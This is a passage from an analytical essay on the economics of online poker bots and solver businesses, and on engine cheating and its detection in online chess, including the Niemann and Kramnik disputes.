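Rake was lower in the 2009–2010 records. Dividing the average loss per account by the average number of hands gives a rake of 9.4 bb/100 at a $0.25 big blind, 5.1 at $2 and 1.8 at $10. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that rake averaged 16 bb/100 across accounts but only 6.6 across all hands. People who played few hands evidently paid more per hand, probably because they entered more pots. A bot that folds most of its hands would pay less than the average.

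### What one account earns

An account's hourly income is the number of tables, times hands per hour at each, times the win rate after rake divided by 100, times the big blind. Four tables at 75 hands an hour, with a win rate of 4 bb/100 and a $1 big blind, give:

4 × 75 × 4/100 × $1 = $12 an hour

The speed is realistic, since Potter van Loon and colleagues put online play at 60 to 80 hands an hour per table. But the win rate is optimistic, since BlackRain79 (2024) calls 1 to 2 bb/100 good at PokerStars and 3 to 4 great, even after rakeback. At 1.5 bb/100, the same account would earn $4.50 an hour.

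Luck typically moves the result of a single hour by $173 in either direction. Over 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, the expected profit is $24,000 and the typical swing is about $7,700. An owner whose bot wins 4 bb/100 is therefore very likely to make money over a year, but not much from one account.

An owner who moves up to ten times the stakes may earn less than twice as much. Suppose he can find only two suitable tables with a $10 big blind, and wins 1.5 bb/100 against the better players there. He then makes $22.50 an hour, rather than the $120 he would make if profit rose in proportion to the stakes, and luck typically moves each hour's result by more than $1,200.

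Lower rake helps a player who moves up in stakes. The Hendon Mob points out that he would win more big blinds per 100 hands at higher stakes if opponents were equally good at every level. But according to BlackRain79, opponents at higher stakes make fewer costly mistakes, and far fewer of them are recreational players.

There are also fewer tables at higher stakes. Potter van Loon and colleagues counted about 457,000 accounts at the $0.25 level and 34,000 at the $10 level. Only 17% of all accounts played at more than one of the three levels, so most weak players did not follow the winners to higher stakes. At 70 hands an hour, the hands recorded at $10 would have kept only about ten tables running around the clock, and fifteen accounts playing four tables each would fill all the seats.

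The records missed some hands, so the real number of tables was higher. Even so, a group of bots playing such a small game would meet the same opponents every day, and those opponents would have enough money at stake to study how the bots play.

### When bots meet other bots

A simple model, with made-up numbers, shows how bots reduce each other's profits. Suppose that bots play a share *b* of all hands on a site. Each wins *e* big blinds per 100 hands when all its opponents are human, wins nothing from other bots, and pays *r* in rake. If bots and people sit down at random, a bot's profit is:

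e(1 − b) − r

With e = 15 and r = 6, the first bot on the site makes 9 bb/100. When bots play 30% of the hands, each makes 4.5, and at 60% they make nothing.

The bots' total profit is their profit rate multiplied by their share of the hands, b, which gives b × [e(1 − b) − r]. It is highest when b is half the share at which profits disappear. Here the maximum is at 30%, where the bots together make 1.35 big blinds for every 100 player-hands on the site. The operator collects 6 big blinds from the same hands, more than four times as much.

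The result depends heavily on how much better the bots are than the people:

| Bots' edge over people (*e*) | Bots' share at which profit is zero | Share at which total profit peaks | Peak profit per 100 player-hands | Peak profit as a share of rake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bb/100 | 40% | 20% | 0.40 bb | 7% |
| 15 bb/100 | 60% | 30% | 1.35 bb | 23% |
| 25 bb/100 | 76% | 38% | 3.61 bb | 60% |

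A single owner of all the bots would stop adding them at the peak. When the bots have separate owners, one more bot at 30%, with e = 15, still makes 4.5 bb/100 for its owner, but it lowers the other bots' combined profit by the same amount. New owners therefore have a reason to keep joining until hardly anyone makes a profit. This is a problem for a company like BF Corp, which ended up selling its bot to anyone who wanted it.

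The anonymous analyst estimated that bots played 73% of the hands at QQPK. If so, they would have needed to beat people by more than 22 bb/100 to cover a rake of 6 bb/100. The comparison is rough because QQPK's figures are for tournaments, which charge a fee instead of rake, but it suggests that outside owners would have needed very weak opponents or generous rewards to profit.

An edge of 15 bb/100 is optimistic for an ordinary site. In the records from 2009 and 2010, the top 10% of players by win rate in the first half of the year won 5.1 bb/100 before rake in the second half. A bot with that win rate would lose 0.9 bb/100 after a rake of 6 bb/100, even if it were the only bot on the site. The ten PokerStars bots that players uncovered in 2010 did make money, but at most about 1.4 bb/100.

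A much stronger player could do better. Potter van Loon and colleagues found an average gap of 21.2 bb/100 between the win rates of the best 1% of players and the worst 1%. But a bot gets an edge that large only if it keeps finding the worst players.

### Rakeback and people who leave

Rakeback lowers the effective *r*. Poker Rift reports that British PokerStars customers can now get back at most 40% of their rake. With the full 40%, a bot's rake falls from 6 to 3.6. If e = 15, the bots' peak profit then rises from 1.35 to 2.17 big blinds per 100 player-hands, and they can play 76% of the hands, instead of 60%, before their profit falls to zero. Rakeback can therefore make bots profitable that would otherwise lose money.

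People leaving has the opposite effect. Suppose bots play 3,000 of every 10,000 hands and together win 135 big blinds. If people then play half as much and the bots play as much as before, the bots' share of hands rises to 46% and their profit drops to 62 big blinds. The remaining people now lose 12.9 bb/100 instead of 10.5, which gives them more reason to leave. If the weakest players leave first, the bots' edge also shrinks, and a fall in *e* from 15 to 11 would wipe out their remaining profit.

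There is some evidence that people stop after losing. Of the players with at least 1,000 hands in the first half of the year, those who played fewer than 100 hands in the second half lost 79.9 bb/100 on average, compared with 4.6 for the rest. Potter van Loon and colleagues explain that a losing streak can use up a player's budget and end his play, while a winner keeps going. This pattern would appear even if everyone were equally skilled, so it doesn't show how many people leave because their opponents are too good.

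Luck also delays players' reaction to bots. One of the researchers wrote on The Conversation that novices would not stay long if luck played no part. In the model, a human player loses 6 bb/100 without bots and 10.5 bb/100 when bots play 30% of the hands. Over an evening of 200 hands, the player's chance of finishing ahead falls only from 47% to 44%, too small a drop to notice. Over 5,000 hands, it falls from 34% to 23%.

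### How much money there is to win

Using data from 4.6 million poker accounts, Fiedler and Wilcke (2012) estimated in *The Market for Online Poker* that six million people worldwide paid $3.61 billion in rake in 2010, an average of about $600 each. Chellel's estimate for 2024 is about $3 billion, a sixth lower even before adjusting for inflation. The two estimates used different methods, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but they show no sign of growth that would have allowed many more players to win.

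Laws can shrink the market suddenly. The United States accounted for about 27% of revenue in 2010, and the next year US authorities shut down the largest sites serving American players.

Most players bring little money to the game. Ingo Fiedler studied 2,127,887 PokerStars accounts over six months for *The Gambling Habits of Online Poker Players* (2012) and found that most people play only a few times and for very low stakes. In the records of Potter van Loon and colleagues, 59% of accounts played fewer than 100 hands. The median account at the $0.25 level lost 19 big blinds, or $4.75. A bot owner would need the entire losses of about 210,000 such accounts to make $1 million, with nothing going to rake.

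The most active 12% of accounts played 90% of the hands, so a bot that joins tables at random spends most of its time against experienced opponents.

The same records also give a rough idea of how much bots could have won at each level. The table below puts the number of hands and the average rake into the model, and shows the most that all the bots together could have made in a year:

| Big blind | Player-hands recorded | Rake | Peak profit if e = 10 | Peak profit if e = 15 |
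|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 190.6 million | 9.4 bb/100 | about $5,000 | about $250,000 |
| $2 | 229.1 million | 5.1 bb/100 | about $2.7 million | about $7.5 million |
| $10 | 36.4 million | 1.8 bb/100 | about $6.1 million | about $10.5 million |

Three-quarters of the accounts played at the $0.25 level, where a bot could win almost nothing without rakeback. The profit figures for high stakes are much higher, but they assume that a bot has the same edge against stronger players. With an edge of 5 bb/100, peak profit at the $10 level would be about $1.8 million. To make $10.5 million there, bots would have had to play 44% of all hands without anyone driving them out.

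These figures cover three stakes on one site, and the company that collected the hands missed some. The real amounts could have been several times larger. But the figures show why a business that took in $10 million a year, as BF Corp reportedly did, would have wanted partners on many sites.

### Why operators protect losing players

A site has a reason to limit how fast its winners win, even when none of them cheats. Suppose a recreational player deposits $200 and plays one table with a $1 big blind. If everyone at the site plays equally well, he loses only the rake of 6 bb/100, and his money lasts about 44 hours on average. If strong players take 30% of the seats and have an edge of 15 bb/100 over him, his money lasts about 25 hours. The strong players keep 18% of the money that he and others like him lose, or about $37 of every $200.

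This calculation is the same whether the winners are bots or professionals. The site earns less from each deposit, and its customer gets 19 fewer hours of play for his money. He may be less willing to deposit again.

Sites can respond by cutting rakeback. Rewards based on volume go mainly to the regulars who play most of the hands, so cutting them can save the site money and reduce the winners' profits. But the site also risks losing players who keep tables open. According to Poker Rift, some players moved to offshore sites such as CoinPoker after PokerStars reduced its rewards in Britain following a tax increase.

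Raising rake costs every player money, including recreational players. Card Player reported that PokerStars, which then controlled about 70% of the online market, announced changes that would increase rake by 4% overall and said it would still be the cheapest large site. The professional Daniel Negreanu wrote in Card Player that the changes were meant to increase revenue, not to "improve the ecosystem". In the model with e = 15, a 4% increase would cut the bots' peak profit by only about 5%, and people would lose slightly faster.

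Limits on table selection target winning players better. Nachos Poker teaches its students that weak players are the only source of profit at almost all stakes. A regular who can choose the tables with the weakest opponents has a much larger edge than one who sits down at random. If choosing tables raises a bot's edge from 15 to 25 bb/100, the bots' peak profit almost triples.

An operator can prevent bots from seeking out weak players by assigning seats itself or hiding usernames until a player sits down. Disabling automatic color-coding of weak players, as the iPoker network did, serves the same purpose. But these measures also make it harder for honest players to avoid opponents they suspect of being bots.

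The BF Corp founders' proposal to match players by skill would go further. Chellel compared it to a tennis club, where a new member starts in the lowest league. A bot with a long record would have to play other strong players. But a bot on a new account would start among the beginners, and its owner could keep it there by having it lose on purpose occasionally or by opening another account.

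## Selling solvers and training tools

A company that sells poker software can earn money without having to win at poker. It doesn't need accounts in other people's names, and poker sites can't seize its income. But each customer it helps becomes a tougher opponent for its other customers.

### From desktop programs to online libraries

The first widely used solver, PioSOLVER, came out in 2015, according to the Ritz Herald, and competitors such as GTO+ and MonkerSolver followed. These programs run on the customer's computer. *PokerKit* (2023), a paper on poker simulation software, explains that such solvers first build a tree of the game and then compute an equilibrium, which takes longer.

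The tree grows quickly with every option the user allows. Suppose two players have seen the flop, and the solver allows one bet size and no raises. There are then three ways for a betting round to end with both players still in the hand: both check, the first player bets and is called, or the first player checks and calls a bet. That makes nine betting sequences over the flop and turn. There are 2,352 ways to deal the turn and river cards, so the tree contains 21,168 different river positions. Adding a second bet size increases the totals to 25 sequences and 58,800 river positions, and the solver needs a strategy for every possible hand in each position.

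In early tests on a home computer, PioSOLVER took between seven and 41 minutes to solve each of three sample situations to within 0.05% of the pot, while Jesolver, a competing solver, took between half a minute and ten minutes. The tests come from Jesolver's own web page, Jeskola's *Jesolver*. Jesolver's free version solves any turn or river but only one flop, so customers pay to solve other flops, which take the most computing.

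The next step was to solve common situations in advance and sell access to the answers. A Card Player writer who helped build one such library, RangeTrainerPro, says it would take him more than an hour to set up and look up a situation on his own, compared with 30 seconds on the website. The library covers more than 200 situations. Its game trees often need 128 to 256 gigabytes of memory, and the results fill more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). Thousands of subscribers can share one copy, which few players could store at home.

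GTO Wizard became the best-known of these services. It turned six in November 2026, according to PokerNews' *GTO Wizard Celebrates 6th Birthday With Free Elite Access for All* (2026). Pitt and Robinson report in *GTO Wizard Review 2026* that it has more than ten million stored solutions. PokerNews promotes the service through its own discount link, so its praise is not independent.

### Solving in seconds

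No library can cover every stack and bet size. In mid-2023 the company released GTO Wizard AI, which lets customers enter their own ranges and stack sizes, as Card Player reports. AiToolGo's *Revolutionizing Poker Training with GTO Wizard AI* describes it as a partnership with Ruse AI and says it handled only two-player situations.

Provost and colleagues, who work for GTO Wizard, write that the program combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with a neural network trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. DeepStack used a similar combination in 2017 to choose each action within seconds.

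In September 2026 GTO Wizard extended fast solving to tournament decisions before the flop. These decisions are harder to solve because tournament chips don't have a fixed value in money. The usual way to convert chips to money, the independent chip model (ICM), assumes each player's chance of winning the tournament equals their share of the chips.

Suppose three players with equal stacks are competing for prizes of $500, $300 and $200, so each stack is worth $333. One player bets everything and another considers calling. If he calls and wins, he has two-thirds of the chips, worth 2/3 × $500 + 1/3 × $300 = $433. If he loses, he gets $200. He risks $133 to gain $100, so he needs to win at least 57% of the time. In a cash game, slightly under half would be enough because of the money already in the pot. The required percentage depends on every player's stack and on the prizes.

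*More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026), citing the company's blog, reports that changing one of those numbers used to mean waiting about 30 minutes for a new solution. GTO Wizard now solves most of these situations in about a second, even on a phone. It accepts up to nine players and 4,096 entrants, but no more than three players can reach the flop.

### What the tools cost

PioSOLVER buyers originally paid once. In December 2016, a forum user was looking for someone to split a $475 copy that came with two activations (improvementss, 2016, *Getting PIOSolver*). UKNIP, a British news site, puts the price of PioSOLVER's Edge version and GTO Wizard at "between $30 and $549" but doesn't say which figure applies to which product.

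Most newer products charge by the month. Bitcoinist's *GTO Strategy Launches*, a promotional article from June 2026, gives the prices of a new competitor to GTO Wizard. Phone apps are cheaper. Apple's App Store lists Preflop+, which teaches play before the flop, and its *Solver+ Poker* page lists a solver sold for a single payment.

| Product | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Preflop+ | $9.99 a month, $79.99 a year or $129.99 once |
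| Solver+ | $299.99 once |
| GTO Strategy, Standard | $39 a month |
| GTO Strategy, Elite | $79 a month |
| GTO Wizard, Ultra | $359 a month, or $289 a month on an annual plan |
| Jesolver | $499,000 for 1,000 users |

The Ultra prices are the regular ones Pitt gives, which followed an introductory offer that ended on October 15, 2026. GTO Wizard also has a free tier and cheaper subscriptions, which UKNIP puts at $30 to $100 a month. Discounts, such as half off a three-year subscription in November, make the average payment harder to estimate.

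Neither Provost and colleagues' paper nor Pitt's report on the Ultra prices gives GTO Wizard's revenue or number of paying customers. A thousand people paying for Ultra all year would bring in about $3.5 million, but the company may have far fewer Ultra subscribers and many more customers on cheaper plans.

### How many subscriptions equal a bot

The bot account in the earlier example made $12 an hour at four tables with a $1 big blind, or $24,000 over 2,000 hours. An annual Ultra subscription costs $3,468, so seven subscriptions bring in slightly more than the bot:

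$24,000 / $3,468 = 6.9

The table also includes a bot with a more typical win rate and the ring whose records leaked in 2020. The ring's figure is the total in those records, which may cover more or less than a year.

| Income from playing | Ultra subscriptions for a year | GTO Strategy Standard subscriptions for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 (one bot at $4.50 an hour) | 3 | 20 |
| $24,000 (one bot at $12 an hour) | 7 | 52 |
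| $3,675,000 (leaked ring, including rakeback) | 1,060 | 7,853 |

These amounts are before costs. A seller pays for programmers, servers and promoters. A bot's owner pays for identities and replaces whatever a site seizes. If a site closed his account every three months with $2,500 in it, he would lose $10,000 of his $24,000 and need four identities a year. Four or five Ultra subscriptions would then bring in as much as he had left.

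Serving one customer takes nearly as much software as serving a thousand, and finding a thousand customers is much harder than finding seven. Someone with one working bot and no product may well make money sooner by playing. Selling has the advantage once the business grows, because a new subscriber uses only a little more computing, while a new bot account takes up a seat and competes with the owner's other accounts for the same weak opponents.

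The market for the most expensive subscriptions is also limited, because they make financial sense mainly for professionals and people who play for high stakes, although some customers study for enjoyment. For someone who plays 400 hands a day with a $1 big blind, winning one more big blind per 100 hands (bb/100) is worth $1,460 a year, so Ultra would have to add 2.4 bb/100 to pay for itself. With a $0.25 big blind, it would have to add 9.5 bb/100, which is more than almost anyone wins. GTO Strategy's Standard plan would have to add only 1.3 bb/100 at those lower stakes.

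### Selling an edge that shrinks

Pokerati's *The Next Evolution of Poker Training* (2026), an article promoting the training company PeakGTO, claims that nearly every serious player now has access to solver results but win rates have not risen in proportion. It blames how players study. Luke Johnson, PeakGTO's first official coach, says players don't understand "when and when not to listen to the solver".

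Part of the explanation is simpler. Players win money from each other, so they can't all raise their win rates by studying the same material. Suppose five regulars share a table with a recreational player who loses 50 bb/100 to them before rake. Each regular wins 10 and pays 6 in rake, which leaves 4 bb/100. One of them then buys a training tool and improves by 5 bb/100, all of it at the expense of the other four:

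| Who has the tool | Regular with the tool | Regular without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 4 bb/100 |
| One regular | 9 bb/100 | 2.75 bb/100 |
| Four regulars | 5.25 bb/100 | −1 bb/100 |
| All five | 4 bb/100 | – |

Once all five have bought the tool, they win as much as before but also pay for the subscription, which costs a full-time player about 0.6 bb/100 at Ultra's price. Nobody can safely cancel, because the only regular without the tool loses money. A training company can therefore keep its customers even after they lose the advantage it sold them.

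The example assumes that solvers help only against other regulars. If they also help regulars win more from recreational players, all five can gain, but the recreational player's money runs out sooner. Johnson says that against recreational players he abandons equilibrium play from the start and tries to exploit their mistakes, though he thinks a player needs to know the theory to do this well.

Customers also get much less than the program's full strength, because they have to remember what they learned and apply it within seconds. A training company's customers become somewhat better players, whereas a bot operator who sells copies of his program creates opponents that play exactly as well as his own bots.

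### What the researchers did with their programs

Oskari Tammelin, one of the four researchers who essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, sells Jesolver, which he developed from the techniques he used for that work. It costs $499 per user, but he sells licenses only in bulk and accepts only bitcoin.

Eric Jackson instead began letting researchers and hobbyists test their programs against Slumbot over the internet in 2021. GTO Wizard now offers the same kind of testing against its AI, which also helps advertise the product it sells. Brown and Sandholm kept their programs private and held shares in the company that licensed their earlier code. According to The Ritz Herald, a 2020 review found that the methods behind Pluribus were spreading to auctions, security problems and negotiation.

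None of these researchers is known to have secretly used a program to play for money. This is weak evidence about whether doing so would have been profitable, since anyone who did it had good reason to hide it, and the researchers also had careers and reputations to lose.

### Selling to cheats

Critics of solver companies can point out that solvers have become more useful to cheats as they have become faster. A player can't wait 30 minutes for an answer during a hand, but he can wait a second and read it on a phone next to his computer. The companies also earn the same subscription fee from cheats as from honest students.

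Solver sellers say, first, that they try to prevent customers from using the software during online play. PioSOLVER and Jesolver will not run while certain poker sites are open on the same computer. But Jeskola, which makes Jesolver, names only PokerStars and Full Tilt, so its block would not affect someone playing at GGPoker. Neither program can detect a poker site open on another computer, and a PioSOLVER license with two activations lets the buyer install it on a second machine.

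Online services can do more about cheating than sellers of desktop solvers because they keep records. GTO Wizard's records helped GGPoker close 31 accounts in 2025. A desktop solver doesn't send each calculation to a company that could compare it with a poker hand, so moving solvers online made cheating faster but also easier to trace. GTO Wizard's help is therefore useful, though a careful cheat can switch to a desktop program or save solutions before playing. Nobody has published how many of those 31 players stopped cheating and how many changed tools.

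According to the Ritz Herald, critics of the partnerships also say that operators create a conflict of interest by giving solver companies detailed information about their players. The companies reply that they use the information only to protect the games. An outside audit of who can see it would help settle the dispute.

The two businesses have other ties. GTO Strategy runs competitions with real-money prizes through an exclusive arrangement with CoinPoker. Patrick Leonard, who helped develop the tool, is also a CoinPoker ambassador. An operator may be slower to act against a product that brings it customers, although there is no evidence that CoinPoker has been.

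### Why sell instead of play?

GTO Wizard already owns much of what a bot operator would want. Provost and colleagues describe its program, which can play cash games with rake, tournaments and tables with more than two players. The company chose to sell training, which may suggest that it would have earned less by playing.

That doesn't follow, because the company would also have to break the sites' rules. If anyone found out, it could lose many of its subscribers and its partnership with GGPoker. A business with $3 million in legal income would be foolish to risk that income for another $1 million from bots, even if the bots were certain to win. Its owners may also not want to cheat people.

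A player who sells solvers or training tools may still be able to win at poker. GTO Strategy grew out of a tool that the high-stakes professional Rory Young launched in 2021, and its developers worked with Owen Messere, whom Bitcoinist describes as one of the world's best cash-game players. A professional can play honestly and also sell what he knows, which gives him some income that doesn't depend on his results at the table.

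BF Corp is a better test because its founders were willing to break the sites' rules, so a preference for honest work can't explain why they went from running bots to selling the program. The change suggests that the need to find accounts, deposits and weak opponents limited what they could earn by playing, although they may also have wanted a steadier income or less risk of being caught.

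## Engine cheating in online chess

Chess players have lived with superhuman software for much longer than poker players have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Today a free chess program, or engine, such as Stockfish plays far better than any person, even on an ordinary phone. An engine takes a position and returns the best move it can find, usually within seconds. Cheating online therefore costs nothing, and most people who do it have no chance of winning money.

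### What a chess cheat can win

Most online chess games are played for rating points, which players cannot exchange for money. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the site uses it to find opponents of similar strength. A cheat whose rating rises therefore meets stronger opponents and has to keep cheating to beat them.

Top players can win substantial money in online chess. Chess.com, the largest site, runs Titled Tuesday, a weekly tournament of fast games open only to players with an official title, such as grandmaster. The top six in one season's standings would qualify for the 2026 Esports World Cup, according to *Everything "Fall"ing Into Place As Titled Tuesday Autumn Split Underway*. Chess.com also held a $1 million tournament in 2022.

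Between April and June 2026, Chess.com closed 458,679 accounts for fair-play violations, its term for cheating. Only 61 of them, about one in 7,500, belonged to known titled players, who are eligible to enter Titled Tuesday, and none belonged to a grandmaster.

Even titled players who cheat are mostly caught in games without prizes. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2025) for September reports 24 closures of titled players' accounts, most of them for cheating in ordinary games. The November *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports 16, all but a couple for the same reason. By then, however, Chess.com required everyone in its prize events to run monitoring software called Proctor, and it says cheating there fell significantly. Without this monitoring, some of the titled players caught in ordinary games might have cheated for money.

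### What the closures measure

Chess.com publishes its figures in monthly updates, including *Big Tournaments In A Big Month At Chess.com* (2026) for April, *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) for May and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) for June:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Accounts closed | Titled players among them | Rating points refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,143,850 | 146,200 | 23 | 46.3 million |
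| May | 1,137,272 | 163,856 | 20 | 51.3 million |
| June | 1,043,289 | 148,623 | 18 | 46.1 million |

Chess.com was closing about 105,000 accounts a month in early 2025, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The increase could mean more cheaters, more players or better detection.

These are counts of accounts, not people. Someone who loses a free account can open another in minutes, and is counted again if that one is also closed for cheating. Nearly 40% of closed accounts are no more than two weeks old, according to *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*.

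The figures also depend on where Chess.com sets its software's thresholds, because algorithms make 90% of the closures without human review, according to *Titled Review Process Explained*. When the site was closing 100,000 accounts a month, that left about 10,000 for a team of 30 to review, or more than 300 per person, with titled players reviewed more closely.

The monthly updates do not include the number of confessions. Under its *Fair Play Policy*, Chess.com may give a second account to a banned player who acknowledges the violation in writing. An innocent professional might sign to get back to work, so even a full count of confessions would be imperfect evidence that the bans were right. Chess.com also reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first three months of 2025 and granted 0.2%, or about 56. This low rate could mean that the bans were very accurate or that Chess.com rarely reverses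 its decisions.

### Kenneth Regan's test

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player, developed the best-known public method for detecting engine use. It asks whether someone chose the engine's moves more often than a player of his rating should:

1. The analyst collects the games and leaves out opening moves that players know by heart and positions in which one side is already winning easily.
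2. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each remaining position.
3. A statistical model, fitted to many games by players of every level, estimates how likely someone with this rating is to choose each move. Almost everyone finds a move that is far better than the rest. If three moves are nearly equal, even a grandmaster often picks one that the engine ranks second or third.
4. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the engine's first choice to get the expected number of matches.
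5. He subtracts this from the actual number and divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much luck typically moves the total.

Suppose nine games contain 250 usable positions. The model gives the player an 80% chance of matching the engine in 100 easy positions and a 40% chance in 150 hard ones. The expected number of matches is 80 + 60 = 140, and the standard deviation is:

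√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.4 × 0.6) = √52 = 7.2

If he matches 170 times, he is 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would do that about once in 60,000 attempts, so a site that tested a million honest players would still flag about 16 of them. Regan also runs a similar test on the size of a player's errors, which can catch someone who avoids the engine's first choice but never makes a serious mistake.

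The test depends on an accurate rating. If the player is a teenager who has improved faster than his rating, his true expected number of matches might be 150, and 170 would then be only 2.8 standard deviations above it. The test can also mislead if an accuser picks only the best of a player's tournaments. An honest player has about a 2% chance of scoring two standard deviations too high in any one tournament, but a 37% chance of doing so at least once in 20.

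### One good move a game

A strong player can cheat by using an engine only for the position that will decide the game. He may not even need the engine to show him the move, because if he knows that a winning move exists, he knows to keep looking.

In the example, a player who consults the engine in three hard positions per game matches it on 1.8 more moves per game, because he would have found 1.2 of the three moves anyway. After nine games he is about 2.2 standard deviations above expectation, and one honest player in 80 would score at least that high by luck. If he consults the engine once a game, he is only 0.75 standard deviations above expectation after nine games, and almost a quarter of honest players would score at least that high. He would have to play nearly 280 games to stand out as much as the player with 170 matches.

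Checking results can miss the same players. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* compares a year of the event's results with what Chess.com expected from each player. The site eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who did better than expected at least once, and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did, for cheating in the event. Players in the first group were therefore about five times as likely to be caught. But the closures came to about 24 players in the first group and 26 in the second, so about half of those caught had never done better than expected.

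### Hans Niemann

On September 4, 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, in a live tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day and posted a video clip of a football manager saying he would be in big trouble if he spoke. Many people took this as an accusation of cheating. According to Chess.com's *Hans Report*, the site privately told Niemann the same day that it had closed his account and withdrawn his invitation to its championship.

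Niemann publicly admitted that he had cheated online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in a live game. He said that at 16 he had wanted a higher rating so he could play stronger opponents.

In October, Chess.com published a report alleging that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, far more than he had admitted, and that some were for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. But cheating online is not evidence that he cheated against Carlsen over the board, and Chess.com did not claim to have proof that he had. The company was also buying Carlsen's chess business, which gave outsiders a reason to want an independent review.

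Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others that month for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to shut him out of professional chess. A federal judge in Missouri dismissed the case in June 2023 without deciding whether the cheating allegations were true, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com reopened Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

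### Vladimir Kramnik and Daniel Naroditsky

Vladimir Kramnik, a Russian former world champion, began publishing statistics about online players on social media in 2023. He called Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays" and in May 2024 listed 12 top players under a similar heading, according to *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a disciplinary ruling by FIDE, the international chess federation. Kramnik maintained that he was asking for investigations, not accusing anyone, and that the nickname was a joke.

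He repeatedly raised questions about Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular commentator, who denied cheating. Regan later examined Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games for FIDE's Fair Play Commission and found no evidence of cheating.

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. According to The Indian Express' *Vladimir Kramnik banned for 2 years*, the reported cause was a cardiac arrhythmia tied to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without suggesting that the dispute caused it, and Kramnik denied any connection. Friends of Naroditsky told FIDE that he had been deeply distressed by the suspicions and had become obsessed with proving his innocence. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster whom Kramnik had also written about, described panic attacks and a 68-point fall in one of his ratings.

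An accused player can't prove his innocence with statistics, because someone who consulted an engine once a game would get the same normal score on Regan's test as an honest player. This also makes careful cheats hard to catch.

Kramnik's critics focused on his use of streaks. A player who wins 90% of his games against weaker opponents has less than a 1% chance of winning any particular 45 in a row, but over 20,000 games he should have about 17 separate runs of at least that length. David Smerdon, an economist and grandmaster, applied Kramnik's own settings to Chess.com's top 50 fast-chess players and found nothing abnormal. Kramnik replied that FIDE's experts had misrepresented his method, which looked for streaks in which players did better than expected, not just winning streaks. He had not fully disclosed the method, and the panel accepted that the experts could not definitively refute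 it.

On July 3, 2026, the three-member panel nevertheless found Kramnik guilty of eight violations and cleared him of three other charges. It was unanimous on cyberbullying and on failing to act as a role model, but divided on the other six violations, which included making reckless accusations of cheating. The chairman dissented on five, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation and that other leading players' complaints had given Kramnik acceptable grounds for suspicion. The majority thought that Kramnik had accused players by repeatedly naming them and inviting readers to draw conclusions, and that he should have used FIDE's confidential procedure.

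FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. He has appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also seeking about $675,000 from FIDE in a Swiss civil court, according to Kommersant's *Владимир Крамник хочет отсудить у FIDE $675 тыс*.

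### How far the comparison with poker goes

A chess player who cheats heavily with an engine is much easier to detect than a comparable poker cheat, because luck plays a smaller part in chess. Someone who plays 200 points above his official rating scores about 76% against opponents with that rating. If no games are drawn, 15 games put that score two standard errors above the expected 50%. A poker player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands needs 160,000 hands to be two standard errors above breaking even.

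Individual decisions are also better evidence of cheating in chess than in poker. Both chess players see the whole board, and a position often has one best move. Poker solvers often mix actions, so a single choice proves little and an investigator has to compare frequencies. Distinguishing a player who bets 60% of the time, as a solver might recommend, from one who bets 75% of the time would take about 43 examples of the same kind of situation, which may come up only once in several hundred hands.

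Outsiders can check chess games because the record of the moves is complete. Regan could analyze Naroditsky's play without private data from Chess.com. In poker, only the operator sees the folded cards. But open records also make it easier to accuse players on weak evidence, as the Kramnik dispute showed. FIDE's panel noted that nobody responsible for the other chess detection systems uses them to publish data on named individuals. Poker's amateur investigators publish lists, as at QQPK, though they name accounts whose owners are usually unknown.

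Screen monitoring is also safer in chess than in poker, because a recording of a chess player's screen shows nothing the opponent can't see. A recording of a poker player's screen shows the player's hole cards, which the attacker in the 2026 malware case wanted.

The two detection problems are most alike when a strong player gets help only occasionally, because the average over all his decisions barely changes.

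Poker sites have an advantage over chess sites because they can trace the money, as GGPoker says it did after the malware case. Most chess cheats never receive a traceable payment.

Refunds are much easier in chess than in poker. In June 2026 Chess.com gave back an average of 310 rating points for each account it closed, equal to about 39 losses if a player typically loses eight points per loss. Chess.com can create those points for free, while a poker site has to pay refunds in real money. Amateur chess players beaten by an engine usually lose some rating points and get frustrated, so chess can tolerate a level of cheating that would cost recreational poker players their deposits.

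## Whether covert winnings can grow without a response

A poker cheat who wants to win more money needs extra accounts or higher stakes, and both give opponents and operators more to notice.

### The cases side by side

The table gives reported figures, and the cases of Kruse, QQPK and the malware rest on allegations.

| Case | Strength of play | Other inputs | Reported winnings | Duration | Who noticed | Response |
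|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur's bot, 2008 | Intermediate | His own account and time | About $480 in its last month | Nearly two years, including development | PokerStars, probably | Ban, balance seized |
| Ten PokerStars accounts, 2010 | At most about 1.4 bb/100 | Ten accounts | More than $57,000 | About 8 million hands | A player; PokerStars said it was already investigating | Closures and refunds |
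| Svenska Spel, 2013 | Below its makers' own level, they said | A company, premises, other people's names | More than $1.8 million | About a year | A player | Closures, refunds, a failed prosecution |
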